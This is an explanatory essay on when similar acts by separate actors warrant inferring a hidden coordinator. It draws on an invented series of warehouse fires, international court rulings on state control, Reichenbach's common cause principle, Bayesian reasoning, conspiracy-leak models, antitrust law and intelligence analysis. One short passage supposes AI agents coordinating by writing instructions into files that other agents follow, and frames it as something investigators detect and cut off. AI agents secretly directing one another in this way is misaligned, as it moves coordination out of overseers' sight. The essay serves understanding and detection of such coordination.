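# When is it warranted to assume one hidden coordinator behind several separate actors?

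## What it means for one coordinator to stand behind several actors

When several people, groups or machines do similar things at about the same time, an observer may have to decide whether a hidden coordinator is behind them. A coordinator is a single person, body or system whose decisions shape what several actors do. Detectives face this question with a run of burglaries, intelligence services with a string of uprisings, and cyber investigators with break-ins at several companies. Developers of artificial intelligence (AI) face it when separate AI systems misbehave in the same way.

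In an invented case, nine warehouses burn down in five port towns between June and September. Each fire starts at night, at a loading door, with petrol, and all nine buildings belong to companies that export grain. Police in three of the towns each arrest a suspect, and the three suspects appear never to have met. A newspaper writes that "the same hand" lit the fires. The police would benefit from knowing what such a coordinator could start, stop or change, because they could then judge whether catching one more person would end the fires.

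### From chance to control

The nine warehouse fires may be unrelated. If the region loses eight or ten warehouses to grudges and insurance fraud in an ordinary summer, then nine is a normal number, and the fires seem to form a pattern because the newspaper started looking for them after the first one. In that case the cluster is due to chance, and nine separate culprits set the fires without a coordinator.

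A common cause is a shared circumstance that makes actors behave alike although none directs or contacts another. Suppose the harvest failed, bread doubled in price, and people in all five towns turned against the exporters. They set fire to the loading doors because those are made of wood, and they used petrol because everyone has it. Nobody could call off these fires, but a government might still end them all in a week by banning grain exports. From outside, that would look much as if someone had ordered the arsonists to stop.

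Imitation also needs news of the first act. The first arsonist acted for his own reasons, and the others read about him. He started the series without meaning to and cannot stop it.

In tacit coordination, the actors adjust to one another's behaviour without agreement or messages. Each arsonist might watch where the police patrols go after a fire and then strike in a different town. The fires would end up spread as evenly as if someone had assigned the towns. Arresting one arsonist would change what the rest do next, even though no one is directing them.

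Sponsorship is the first of these arrangements to involve an outside party. A sponsor gives money, arms, training or shelter but doesn't decide on particular actions. A foreign grain dealer who pays the arsonists' rent makes more fires possible, and he can make fires harder to set by withholding the rent, but he can't choose which warehouse burns or spare a particular one.

Directing particular acts goes further. For example, someone tells a certain man to burn a certain building on Thursday. The director can cause that fire and can usually cancel it on Wednesday, but he may know nothing about a fire the same man sets on his own initiative a week later.

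Control is the strongest form of coordination. The coordinator can order and stop both individual actions and the campaign as a whole. If he says in August that the fires must end, the actors set none in September.

A real series can include both coordinated and independent acts. Six of the nine fires might have been set on orders, two might be copycat fires and one might be an insurance fraud, so the observer has to ask whether each fire was ordered, as well as whether a coordinator was behind the set.

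### Two courts and two thresholds

Lawyers need to draw a line somewhere on this scale, because a state is responsible for people who act on its behalf in a way that it isn't for people it only helped. Two international courts drew it in different places.

In the 1980s the United States supported the contras, rebels who fought the Sandinista government of Nicaragua. Nicaragua took the United States to the International Court of Justice, the United Nations court for disputes between states, and argued that the contras were mercenaries with no real autonomy, so their killings and kidnappings were American acts. ICJ (1986) held that the United States had largely financed, trained, equipped, armed and organised the main contra force, and that the rebels had planned some operations at least in close collaboration with American advisers. Edgar Chamorro, a former contra leader, said the Central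 Intelligence Agency (CIA) had chosen or approved the members of the general staff. He also described a 1983 CIA directive to leave farms and crops alone and a 1984 directive to do the opposite.

This was not enough for the court, which required proof that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the crimes took place, because the contras could well have committed such crimes without American control. The contras' dependence on American aid gave the United States the potential to control them, but the judges wanted proof that it had done so. Nicaragua's lawyers also pointed out that new American funding had preceded every contra offensive. The court accepted that an offensive might have to wait for funds, but not that whoever supplied the funds had therefore planned it.

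The question came back in the criminal case of Duško Tadić, a Bosnian Serb charged with "grave breaches" of the Geneva Conventions, war crimes that applied only if the war was international. In 1992 Bosnian Serb forces were fighting their own country's government, so the war looked internal unless those forces were acting for neighbouring Yugoslavia. The appeals judges of the International Criminal Tribunal for the former Yugoslavia found the Nicaragua test unpersuasive and, for organised armed groups, replaced it with "overall control" (ICTY, 1999). A state has overall control when it finances, trains or equips a group and also helps organise, coordinate or plan its military actions. The test does not require proof that the state ordered each operation.

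The judges reasoned that the rule exists to stop states from using private individuals to do what their own officials may not. An organised group has a chain of command, and its members normally obey its head, so a state that controls the group need not instruct them one by one. States already answer for their own soldiers even when they disobey orders, and the judges saw no reason to hold states less responsible for militias they control. They also cited earlier tribunals that had held Iran responsible for its revolutionary guards, and Mexico for an irregular auxiliary of its army, without asking whether anyone had ordered the act in question.

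For lone agents and loose crowds, the ICTY kept the stricter rule that the state must have given specific instructions or publicly approved the act afterwards. One of its examples is from 1916, when a few individuals set fire to a terminal in New York harbour at the request of the German authorities. The three suspects in the port towns would also fall under this rule, unless the police could show that they belonged to an organised body with a chain of command. Later approval matters because a state can become the coordinator after an act has begun. The ICJ could not establish that the Iranian state had instructed the students who seized the American embassy in Tehran in 1979. But Iran's leaders then endorsed the occupation and ordered the students to continue it, and the court treated the students as agents of Iran from that point.

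The Tadić case also shows how the same facts can fail one test and pass the other, because the appeals judges kept the trial judges' findings of fact but applied overall control instead of effective control. When the Yugoslav army formally withdrew from Bosnia on 19 May 1992, its Bosnian Serb soldiers stayed behind as an army with a new name, keeping their equipment and most of their commanders. The Yugoslav government in Belgrade kept paying the officers. The new army depended almost completely on Yugoslav supplies for its offensives, and a communications link joined the two headquarters. The trial judges had no evidence that Belgrade had ordered the attacks in the Prijedor district, where the charges arose, so the case for effective control failed. The appeals judges found overall control, which did not require such an order.

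The appeals judges reached a different result partly because they changed the test and partly because they read the evidence with more suspicion. The trial judges had noted that the two armies wanted the same things, so Belgrade had little need to control its ally and could coordinate with it instead. The appeals judges concluded from the same shared aims that Belgrade had little need to issue special orders, so the lack of such orders proved nothing. They added that Belgrade had set out to hide its commanding role, and that the trial judges had largely accepted the appearance it created.

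Both readings fit two armies that agree, so we can tell which is right only when the parties fall out. The two wars allow a rough comparison. In August 1994 Belgrade appeared to cut off its support for the Bosnian Serb leadership, which soon found that it had little choice but to give in. The ICTY took this as a sign of how much control Belgrade had, though it treated the events of those later years as confirmation, not as direct proof of who commanded whom in 1992. The contras went on fighting after American military aid lapsed in October 1984, and the ICJ treated this as evidence that they weren't completely dependent on the United States. The comparison isn't clean, since humanitarian aid from Washington and money from private Americans still reached the contras. Even so, it tests whether the supposed coordinator can make the others stop, which is what an observer most wants to know.

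The ICJ kept to its own test in 2007, when it ruled on Bosnia's claim that Belgrade was responsible for the genocide at Srebrenica in July 1995. It reasoned that a state answers only for its own conduct, and that overall control stretches the link between that conduct and the state's responsibility "almost to breaking point". The evidence pointed to a decision by members of the Bosnian Serb army's main staff, without instructions from Belgrade. This doesn't contradict the findings of fact in Tadić, which concerned different crimes three years earlier, so the two courts disagree about the law. Cassese, one of the judges in the Tadić appeal, defended overall control in a 2007 article. He reports that one of the ICJ's objections was that the tribunal had devised its test to decide whether a war was international, not whether a state was responsible. The Tadić judges had already argued that the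 conditions should be the same, because in both cases a court asks whether people acted for a state.

The 2007 ruling also described a weaker relation. According to the ICJ's summary, Belgrade had undeniable influence over the Bosnian Serb forces and could hardly have been unaware of the serious risk, so it had a duty to try to prevent the killings, but it did nothing. A party can thus be in a position to restrain an act it never ordered.

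For an observer who wants to predict events rather than assign guilt, the right threshold depends on the decision. The observer needs to know about overall control to judge whether pressure on Belgrade could end the war, but needs evidence about a specific massacre to judge who ordered it.

### Two ways to be wrong

A false merge treats independent actors as one coordinated body, while a false split treats coordinated actors as independent. The effective control test protects a state from blame for crimes that others chose to commit, but it risks false splits because a careful sponsor can hide behind a militia. The overall control test makes hiding harder, but it raises the risk of a false merge, in which a sponsor is blamed for what its clients did on their own.

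If the police wrongly decide that the foreign grain dealer runs the whole campaign, they spend the autumn watching him while unconnected arsonists keep setting fires. Accusing his government, which had no part in the fires, may needlessly make an enemy of it. The police also lose the chance to play the arsonists off against one another, because they don't look for quarrels within what seems to be a single group. Western governments ran this risk on a far larger scale when they treated the Soviet Union and China as one bloc.

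Mistaking one coordinator's actors for independent ones does the most harm when the coordinator changes the plan. If five town police forces are each sure that their own fires are a local matter, they won't compare notes or keep a common reserve. Each arrest will look like a success, even though the coordinator can recruit a replacement. The coordinator can then have six warehouses burned on one night, in towns that have sent their fire engines elsewhere.

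Whether it is worse to assume a coordinator that doesn't exist or to miss a real one depends on the action that follows. Wrongly assuming a coordinator wastes some time if police pool their files, but it may start a war if a government bombs the supposed sponsor.

### Estimates, cut-outs and AI systems

Anyone who secretly directs others has a reason to use a cut-out, a go-between who keeps the person carrying out an act from knowing who ordered it. An arsonist who took orders from a cut-out can tell the police everything he knows and still not name the coordinator, so an arsonist's inability to name one is only weak evidence that no coordinator exists. Nor does it suggest that there is one, since an arsonist who acted alone couldn't name a coordinator either.

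Intelligence services have to report on such questions before the facts are in. *Analytic Standards* (2015), issued by the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence, sets common rules for how analysts express uncertainty and test their judgements. "Likely" means a probability of 55 to 80 percent, "very likely" 80 to 95 percent, and "almost certain" 95 to 99 percent. Analysts state their confidence separately, based on factors that include the quantity and quality of their sources and their understanding of the topic. An analyst might think it likely that one party ordered the fires, yet have low confidence in that judgement because it rests on a single informant. The rules forbid putting a confidence level and a degree of likelihood in the same sentence, since readers confuse them. Analysts must also assess plausible alternative explanations and name the signs that would change their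 minds. For the warehouse fires, the alternatives would include separate arsonists acting independently in response to a bad harvest or a newspaper report.

In AI, a model is a program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, called its weights. Training sets the weights by adjusting them step by step in response to examples or to scores for the model's output. An instance is one running copy of a model, and a company may run many thousands of instances at once, all with the same weights. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task over many steps by using tools, for instance to run programs or send messages.

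The scale from chance to control applies to these systems, but two instances of one model share all their weights, while two human arsonists rarely have identical upbringings. If both instances respond to the same request in the same odd way, their shared weights could explain it, so the resemblance alone is little evidence that they have communicated. Models from different companies have different weights but may have learned from much of the same text, which is a weaker common cause. Agents can also act under direction, as the arsonists did, when one writes instructions into a file that others read and follow. Investigators can then look for the message and try to cut off the sender.

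## How shared behaviour is weighed as evidence of a coordinator

The usual starting point for this inference comes from the philosopher of science Hans Reichenbach, in *The Direction of Time* (1956). He observed that if both lamps in a room suddenly go out, people look for a burned-out fuse, because two bulbs are unlikely to fail at the same moment by chance. Hofer-Szabó, in *The Common Cause Principle*, quotes the rule Reichenbach drew from such cases: "If an improbable coincidence has occurred, there must exist a common cause."

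### Reichenbach's principle and Sober's objection

Two events A and B are positively correlated when they happen together more often than they would if they had nothing to do with each other:

P(A and B) > P(A) × P(B)

As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) explains, Reichenbach allowed three explanations for such a correlation. Either A causes B, or B causes A, or an earlier event C causes both. In the last case C has to meet four conditions, where P(A | C) means the probability of A given that C happened:

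P(A and B | C) = P(A | C) × P(B | C)

P(A and B | not C) = P(A | not C) × P(B | not C)

P(A | C) > P(A | not C)

P(B | C) > P(B | not C)

Under the first two conditions, once we know whether C happened, learning that A happened doesn't help us predict B. Reichenbach described this by saying that C "screens off" A from B. Under the last two conditions, C makes A and B each more probable. Together, the four conditions entail that A and B are correlated, which is why C counts as an explanation of the correlation.

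Reichenbach's example was a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady tend to fall ill on the same nights because they usually eat at the same restaurants. In the encyclopedia's version, the food is tainted on 10 percent of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after tainted food and 0.1 otherwise, so each is ill on 17 percent of nights. If the illnesses were unrelated, both actors would be ill on about 2.9 percent of nights, but both are ill on 7.3 percent. On tainted nights, both are ill 64 percent of the time (0.8 × 0.8), so their illnesses are uncorrelated on those nights.

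Even so, on a night when both are ill, the probability that the food was tainted is 0.064 ÷ 0.073, or about 0.88. The principle supports inferring a type of cause from a repeated pattern, but it doesn't establish that this cause was at work on a particular night.

Reichenbach's "common cause" can be a coordinator who orders warehouse fires in two towns or a shared circumstance such as a failed harvest, since either can meet the four conditions. An arsonist in one town who copies an arsonist in the other falls under "A causes B". A real correlation between the towns is therefore evidence against coincidence, but the police can't tell from it alone whether to look for a coordinator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Confusions Involving the Common Cause Principle* also points out that something can meet the conditions without being a common cause.

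Holding a cause fixed is still useful to an investigator. When two events have two common causes, fixing only one leaves some correlation. The police could compare weeks in which bread cost the same. If fires in different towns still fell in the same weeks, something besides the price of bread would connect them, perhaps news of earlier fires or a coordinator.

The police would also have to hold the right fact fixed. The philosopher Nancy Cartwright imagined a factory whose process makes a chemical with probability 0.8, and releases a pollutant whenever it makes the chemical. Knowing that the process has started doesn't make the two products independent, since they appear together with probability 0.8, not the 0.64 expected if they were independent. Clark Glymour objected that no such factory exists, but a human coordinator can easily produce a similar pattern. If he decides each Monday whether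 every town will burn that week, the police would have to know what he decided, not just that he exists, to remove the correlation between the towns.

Elliott Sober argued that a correlation does not always justify inferring a common cause, let alone a coordinator. Sea levels in Venice and bread prices in Britain have both risen over the centuries, so years with higher seas tend to have more expensive bread. San Pedro's *Venetian Sea Levels, British Bread Prices* reproduces Sober's illustrative figures for eight years, in which the sea level rises from 22 to 31 and the bread price from 4 to 20. Each is below its average in the first four years and above it in the last four. The probability that each is above average is therefore 1/2, and the probability that both are is also 1/2, whereas it would be 1/4 if they were independent. Yet Sober saw no reason to look for a common cause, since the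 two rise for separate reasons.

Defenders of the principle have two main replies. Kevin Hoover distinguishes an association in a sample from a correlation in the underlying probabilities. Drawing balls from an urn can reveal those probabilities because each draw is independent, but each year's sea level is close to the previous year's, so eight years of readings aren't eight independent draws. Daniel Steel points out that mixing data from two periods can produce a dependence that neither period has on its own. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes a problem with the first reply. An actor who is ill today is more likely to be ill tomorrow, so a rule that excludes series whose values depend on earlier ones might also exclude the theatre troupe example.

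If arson has been rising in every port for ten years, the yearly counts in any two ports will rise together whether or not anyone is coordinating the fires. The police should compare departures from the trend instead, for example by checking whether two ports had unusually bad weeks at the same time.

San Pedro discusses Sober's example alongside a theorem by Hofer-Szabó and colleagues. For any finite set of correlations, one can enlarge the mathematical description so that every correlation has a common cause, possibly hidden, that meets Reichenbach's conditions. Many of these added causes may have no physical meaning, though San Pedro thinks defenders can answer that criticism. Similarly, anyone observing a series of fires can add a hidden party without contradicting the data, so the fact that a coordinator would fit does not by itself support the idea that there is one.

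Sober's own proposal was to compare how probable the evidence is under each rival explanation.

### Three explanations and one payment account

Suppose police records show that the region normally loses only one or two warehouses to fire in a summer, so the police set chance aside as an explanation for the nine fires. Before looking at the details, they give the three remaining explanations these probabilities: 0.10 for a coordinator, 0.60 for a common cause (the failed harvest), and 0.30 for imitation. They might base these starting values, or priors, on what caused earlier series of fires.

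Bayes' rule turns priors into updated probabilities. The police multiply each prior by the probability of the evidence under that explanation, then divide by the sum of the products for all three:

P(H | E) = P(H) × P(E | H) ÷ sum of P(H′) × P(E | H′) over all the explanations H′

The first shared feature is the choice of target, since all nine buildings belong to grain exporters. The police put the probability that a coordinator would choose targets of one kind at 0.9. People angry about bread would also pick exporters with probability 0.7, and imitators would do so with probability 0.8. Multiplying these figures by the starting probabilities of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.3 gives 0.09, 0.42 and 0.24, which add up to 0.75. The probability of a coordinator is then 0.09 ÷ 0.75, or 0.12.

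The police then catch the arsonists and find that a single bank account paid all of them. If there is a coordinator, the probability of this finding is 0.5, because a coordinator might well use one account, though a careful one would pay cash. If the harvest or a newspaper had set the arsonists off, a shared account would be a strange coincidence, with a probability of perhaps 0.01. Multiplying the updated values by these probabilities gives 0.06, 0.0056 and 0.0032, which add up to 0.0688. The probability of a coordinator is now 0.06 ÷ 0.0688, or about 0.87.

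| Explanation | Prior | Probability of similar targets | After the targets | Probability of one account | After the account |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coordinator | 0.10 | 0.9 | 0.12 | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Common cause | 0.60 | 0.7 | 0.56 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Imitation | 0.30 | 0.8 | 0.32 | 0.01 | 0.05 |

The nine matching targets barely change the probability of a coordinator, though they may seem more striking than the bank account. The likelihood ratio is how many times more probable a piece of evidence is under one hypothesis than under another. It is 50 for the bank account but only about 1.2 for the targets, because similar targets are nearly as probable under the rival explanations as under a coordinator. The account alone would have raised the probability of a coordinator from 0.10 to 0.85. Similarity is evidence of a coordinator only to the extent that the rival explanations don't predict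 it. Intelligence analysts make the same comparison in a method called analysis of competing hypotheses.

Different acts can also be evidence of a coordinator if they correspond regularly. Linguists infer that two languages share an ancestor when their sounds correspond regularly, even if the sounds are nothing alike. Latin *du* corresponds to Armenian *erk*, as in *duo* and *erku*, the words for "two". Similarly, men in one town might block a road only on the nights when a warehouse burns in the next, a pattern that anger about bread wouldn't predict.

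The result depends heavily on the 0.01 probability of the shared account under the rival explanations. If the account belongs to a moneylender who serves half the dockworkers on the coast, that probability might be 0.1, and the probability of a coordinator would be about 0.4 instead of 0.87. The police also can't use the account to distinguish someone who chose the targets from a sponsor who only paid. If they had split the 0.10 prior equally between the two, and both predicted the evidence equally well, each would have a probability of about 0.44. To tell them apart, the police would need other evidence, such as an order to stop that every arsonist obeyed.

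A thorough search might instead find no shared account. That would happen with probability 0.5 if there were a coordinator and 0.99 under either rival explanation, so the probability of a coordinator would fall from 0.12 to about 0.06. Someone who is sure there is a coordinator can reply that the coordinator hid his payments, much as some writers held that the Sino-Soviet quarrel was staged. The failed search doesn't count against a coordinator who never leaves such traces, because finding nothing is expected whether or not he exists. For the same reason, it isn't evidence for him.

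### Reports that share a source

The police may multiply likelihood ratios only if the pieces of evidence are independent once the explanation is fixed. This is Reichenbach's screening-off condition again, with the explanation in the place of C. The general form for two pieces of evidence is:

P(E1 and E2 | H) = P(E1 | H) × P(E2 | E1 and H)

Suppose that, before anyone finds the bank account, five newspapers report that a man in a grey coat is directing the fires. Such a report has probability 0.6 if there is a coordinator and 0.2 if there isn't, a ratio of 3. One report raises the probability of a coordinator from 0.12 to 0.29. Five independent reports have a combined ratio of 3⁵, or 243, and raise it from 0.12 to 0.97.

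But if all five papers got the story from one man at the docks, he is a common cause of their reports, and the other four would have printed it after the first did, whether or not it was true. Those four reports therefore have a likelihood ratio of 1, and the probability should stay at 0.29. An observer who counts them separately makes a false split by treating one source as several, which leads him to a false merge, the belief that separate arsonists share a coordinator.

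Similarities between the acts can inflate the probability of a coordinator in the same way. The fires share a type of target, an hour, a type of door and a fuel, and a detective could list ten such features. If he gave each one the same probabilities as the targets and treated them as independent, the probability of a coordinator would rise from 0.10 to 0.41. But the petrol and the wooden doors are not independent, because both follow from the arsonists' lack of special equipment.

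### Acting on a possibility

The police can't read a decision off the probability alone. They also need the costs of the two errors. Let p be the probability of a coordinator, M the cost of a false merge and S the cost of a false split, each measured against the cost of having judged correctly. If the police treat the fires as coordinated, they are wrong with probability 1 − p and expect to lose (1 − p) × M. If they treat the fires as independent, they expect to lose p × S. They do better to assume a coordinator when

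p × S > (1 − p) × M, which rearranges to p > M ÷ (M + S)

Suppose an undetected coordinator would do 20 units of damage that the towns could prevent by pooling their files, and that pooling them when there is no coordinator would waste 1 unit of work. The towns should then pool their files if the probability of a coordinator is above 1/21, or about 0.05, so 0.12 is high enough. Now suppose a minister wants to bomb the foreign grain dealer's port. If bombing the wrong party would do 200 units of harm and failing to bomb the right one would allow 20, the threshold is 200/220, or about 0.91. With the bank account as evidence, the probability is 0.87, which is too low to justify the bombing.

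Police chiefs who pool their files when the probability of a coordinator is 0.12 still think there is probably no coordinator. They act because pooling files takes little effort and missing a real coordinator could do serious harm. A year later, when a joint arson squad has an office and a budget, a newcomer may assume that somebody has established that an organisation exists. The squad will also find more resemblances between the fires because that is its job, and rival explanations may predict most of them. Investigators can guard against this by recording the probability separately from the decision.

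The calculation assumes that the police have only two options. Often they can do something in between, such as wait a week for the bank records, and that may be better than either.

Easterbrook (1984) brought error costs into American antitrust law, where courts judge whether a business practice harms competition. If a court wrongly lets a monopolist carry on, high prices attract new rivals and the market partly corrects the mistake, so he argued that the test should lean towards letting practices stand. In the formula, this correction lowers S, which raises the threshold. His method applies to the port towns, but his conclusion doesn't, because no similar process corrects the mistake of missing an arsonist.

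### Whether a large plot would leak

People often dismiss a supposed plot with the remark that someone would have talked. Silence does count against a coordinator, to the extent that a real plot would have leaked by now. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, tried to calculate how soon that would happen. For a plot with N members, each with probability p of giving it away in any year, the probability L that it has failed after t years is:

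L = 1 − e^(−φt), where φ = 1 − (1 − p)^N

Here p is a leak rate, not the probability of a coordinator. The quantity φ is the probability that at least one member leaks in a given year, and Grimes also uses it as the average number of exposures per year. He assumes that members try to keep the secret, that leaks are independent, and that any single leak ends the plot. He leaves out discovery by outsiders. *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories* later restates the model and describes the process as memoryless, so if membership stays constant, a plot that has lasted twenty years is as likely to fail in the next year as a new one.

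To estimate p, Grimes took three secrets that came out:

- PRISM, the internet surveillance programme of the US National Security Agency (NSA), which Edward Snowden revealed after about six years. Grimes counted all 30,000 NSA staff.
- The Tuskegee study, in which the US Public Health Service withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. Grimes counted 6,700 staff and 25 years.
- Unsound forensic work at the Federal Bureau of Investigation (FBI), with 500 staff and six years.

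He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. This gives minimum values for p of 4.09, 4.20 and 245 in a million per year. At the lowest value, a plot can have about 2,500 members if its risk of exposure is to stay below 5 percent for five years, 1,257 for ten years and 125 for a century. A faked moon landing that involved all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its 1965 peak would have a 95 percent chance of being exposed within 3.7 years.

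Because φ can't exceed 1 in this formula, even a plot with a million members takes about three years to reach a 95 percent chance of exposure. Grimes's largest supposed plots therefore all fail after 3.15 to 3.7 years, despite their very different sizes. He also had to correct the version for plots whose membership changes, because its curves showed the cumulative chance of exposure falling as members died, which is impossible. *Correction* (Grimes, 2016) replaced φt with the integral of φ over time. The results for constant membership didn't change.

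In *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* (2022), the philosopher Kurtis Hagen objects more deeply, mainly because Grimes sampled only exposed plots. Nobody can count the plots that stayed secret, so we don't know what share of all plots leak. Grimes accepts that this might make his estimate of p too high, but thinks his other choices, which all make leaks look less likely, outweigh it. That may be right for the three cases he chose, but he still has no data on plots that stayed secret.

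Hagen also doubts that a single leak ends a plot. People have confessed to taking part in the killings of John F. Kennedy and Martin Luther King, yet the conspiracy theories about those killings have not become accepted fact. He cites the confessions only to show that talking may settle nothing, not to prove the plots. Many plots also need to stay secret only until they are carried out. Another philosopher, M Dentith, points out that none of the three men who exposed Grimes's cases was a conspirator. Hagen replies that they did at least work inside the institutions, but the number of staff who could find out has little to do with how many people an institution employs. The Tuskegee researchers had even published their work in medical journals.

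The number of people who knew matters most for the question of a hidden coordinator. Hagen suggests that perhaps a few hundred people could have revealed a faked moon landing. With 300 such people, the chance of exposure within fifty years is 6 percent using Grimes's lowest value of p, the leak rate per person, and 97 percent using the FBI value. Hagen's correction also applies to the cases that Grimes used to estimate p. If only 300 of the 30,000 NSA staff knew about PRISM, the leak rate per person who knew was a hundred times higher than Grimes's figure. When both counts shrink by the same factor, his predictions barely change. Smaller counts therefore make a supposed plot more likely to have stayed secret only if it told a smaller share of its people than the exposed plots did.

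A coordinator who uses go-betweens limits how many people know who is in charge, and Grimes concedes that only people with adequate knowledge of the deception should count. Suppose 1,000 people take part in an arson campaign for ten years, and p, the yearly chance that each person who knows will reveal the secret, is the FBI value. If all of them know who is in charge, the chance that at least one has revealed it is about 89 percent. If only ten go-betweens know, it is about 2 percent. Ten years of silence should therefore cut the probability of a coordinator from 0.12 to below 0.02 if everyone would have known, but leave it almost unchanged if only the go-betweens would have.

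The other 990 can still describe what happened to them, for example that a stranger gave them money and the address of a warehouse. Their testimony would show that somebody was choosing targets, even if no one could name him. If the police question many arsonists and none reports being given instructions, that is much better evidence against a coordinator than the lack of a name.

### Parallel conduct in antitrust law

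American courts have for decades had to decide when similar behaviour by competing companies proves that they agreed on it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act forbids a "contract, combination, or conspiracy" in restraint of trade, but not separate decisions that happen to have the same effect. A few large sellers may keep prices level because each one knows that its best price depends on what the others charge, and pricing algorithms can produce the same pattern. Lawyers call this conscious parallelism, a form of tacit coordination that isn't unlawful in itself.

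The U.S. Supreme Court case *Bell Atlantic Corp. v. Twombly* (2007) concerned the regional telephone companies that had local monopolies after the break-up of AT&T in 1984. A 1996 law required these companies to share their networks with new competitors. By the time of the lawsuit four remained, and they allegedly controlled at least 90 percent of local service in the 48 contiguous states. Two customers, William Twombly and Lawrence Marcus, sued on behalf of all subscribers, claiming that the four had agreed to obstruct the newcomers, for instance with poor connections and unfair charges, and to stay out of one another's territory. Their evidence of an agreement was mostly that all four had behaved this way. They also quoted the head of one company, who had said that competing in another company's territory might earn quick money but that this didn't make it right.

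The trial court dismissed the case because each company had its own reasons to resist newcomers in its own region, and the customers hadn't given facts to show that staying out of the others' regions went against the companies' apparent interests. An appeals court revived the case, holding that the customers didn't yet need "plus factors", the additional facts lawyers use to tell agreement from mere parallel conduct. The Supreme Court sided with the trial court. The likelihood ratio here is close to 1 because, as the majority reasoned, parallel conduct fits companies responding separately to the same market just as well as it fits a conspiracy.

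The court also gave examples of behaviour that would be enough to start a case. Both sides had agreed that complex and unprecedented price changes by several competitors at the very same time, for no other discernible reason, would qualify. The court quoted a legal treatise for another example, parallel behaviour that would probably not result from chance, from independent responses to common stimuli, or from interdependence without an advance understanding. The explanations the treatise lists include most of the alternatives to a coordinator in the port towns.

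The U.S. Supreme Court set a lower standard for opening an inquiry than for proving an agreement. To win, the customers would have needed evidence tending to exclude independent action. To begin discovery, the stage at which each side can demand the other's documents, they needed only enough facts to raise a reasonable expectation that the documents would reveal an agreement. A case may go ahead even if a judge thinks that proof is improbable. But the majority required more than a bare possibility of agreement because discovery is expensive, citing a report that it can account for as much as 90 percent of litigation costs. The rule risks treating coordinated actors as independent, since the evidence of a secret agreement is likely to be in files that the customers can't yet see.

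In the best-known case of this kind, *Interstate Circuit, Inc. v. United States* (1939), the U.S. Supreme Court inferred an agreement from parallel conduct. StudyBuddy Pro's and Lexplug's summaries of the case for law students give the usual account. Two affiliated cinema chains dominated the showing of new films in many cities in Texas and New Mexico. They sent letters to eight film distributors, proposing conditions on which theatres could receive the distributors' films. Each letter listed all eight addressees, and all eight distributors accepted. The court inferred a conspiracy from this unanimous response to a common invitation, without direct proof that the distributors had agreed with one another.

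The list of addressees matters because a distributor who accepted alone might have lost business to the seven who refused. Eight acceptances are therefore more probable if each distributor expected the others to accept. Lawyers now call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, in which one party (the hub) makes similar deals with several others (the spokes), who know about one another and know that the plan depends on all of them. Without the list, the cinema chains could still have coordinated all eight distributors, but a court would have had much less reason to infer an agreement among the distributors. A coordinator who uses intermediaries to stay hidden prefers spokes who don't know about one another, so a court's failure to find an agreement among the actors doesn't show that they had no coordinator.

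In *Interstate circuit and conspiracy theories*, Orbach argues that courts and scholars have repeated a misguided summary of the case for eight decades. By his account, the cinema chain was negotiating with its own parent company and that company's rivals. If so, the names on the letters don't show who was directing whom, because the apparent coordinator belonged to one of the companies it seemed to be coordinating.

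## How intelligence services judge direction and control

An intelligence service that suspects a foreign government of directing rebels or arsonists cannot order that government to open its files, as an American court can order companies it suspects of a secret agreement. It therefore relies on intercepted messages, informants, captured weapons and bank records. Some of this evidence fits almost any explanation, and some is hard to explain without a coordinator.

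### The evidence, from weakest to strongest

Similar methods and timing are the weakest evidence of a hidden coordinator, because chance, imitation and a common cause can all produce them. *Biases in Perception of Cause and Effect* (1999), a chapter of a CIA handbook for analysts by former officer Richards Heuer, gives an example from the Second World War. Londoners noticed that German bombs fell in clusters and often decided where to live based on their theories about the targets. Later examination showed that the hits were close to random. The Germans presumably did have a plan, but their aims changed and they often failed to achieve them. The Londoners were right that one party had sent all the bombs, but the pattern they saw couldn't help them predict where the next one would fall.

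Two rebel groups that carry the same model of rifle may or may not share a supplier. Factories in many countries make the most common models, and each group could have bought from a different dealer or looted a different army depot. The rifles are stronger evidence of a sponsor when only one government makes them and it doesn't sell them abroad. Even then, they are evidence only of sponsorship, because a government can supply rifles without choosing the targets.

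Money is more informative if analysts know what it paid for. A monthly allowance supports a group whatever it does next, so it points to sponsorship rather than control. A fee paid only if a particular building is burned is close to an order. Payments can still mislead, because someone may accept a fee for something they had already decided to do.

Training is evidence that two parties once worked closely together, but the skills outlast the relationship. Fighters who learned bomb-making from a foreign army can break with it, or teach people who have never met a foreign instructor, and the bombs each group makes will still resemble the army's.

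Frequent messages between a suspected coordinator and the actors mean he could have given orders. If analysts can count the messages but not read them, they can't tell an order from a request for money, a complaint or a plea to stop. Allies of equal standing also exchange frequent messages.

A genuine order sent before an attack, naming the place and date, is strong evidence of direction if the actors then carried it out. But subordinates don't always follow orders. In the late 1880s, Washington and Berlin were trying to settle a dispute over Samoa while their agents on the islands behaved provocatively. *Hypotheses on Misperception* (Robert Jervis, 1968) recounts that decision-makers on each side tended to assume that their own agents were obeying instructions and that the other side's agents were carrying out official policy. Anyone who read Berlin's instructions would have learned what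 Berlin wanted, but its agents were doing something else.

The best evidence of control is that the actors stopped when the supposed coordinator told them to, ideally when they wanted to continue. Iranian-backed militias in Iraq provided a partial test in early 2024. On 28 January, a drone killed three American soldiers at a base in Jordan. Reuters later reported that Esmail Qaani, commander of the Qods Force, the Revolutionary Guard's foreign operations branch, met the militias in Baghdad on 29 January and asked them to pause their attacks. All but one agreed, and attacks on American forces in Iraq and Syria soon stopped. But the militias also had other reasons to stop. The United States was threatening retaliation and then bombed dozens of targets, and Kataib Hezbollah, a leading militia, said it had stopped to avoid embarrassing the Iraqi government. The pause is good evidence of Iranian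 influence, but a militia that could refuse Qaani's request was not fully under his control.

Such tests are rare while the two sides agree, as Belgrade and the Bosnian Serb army did in 1992. Analysts therefore have to base most judgements about control on evidence that would also fit sponsorship without control.

### Why observers see too much direction

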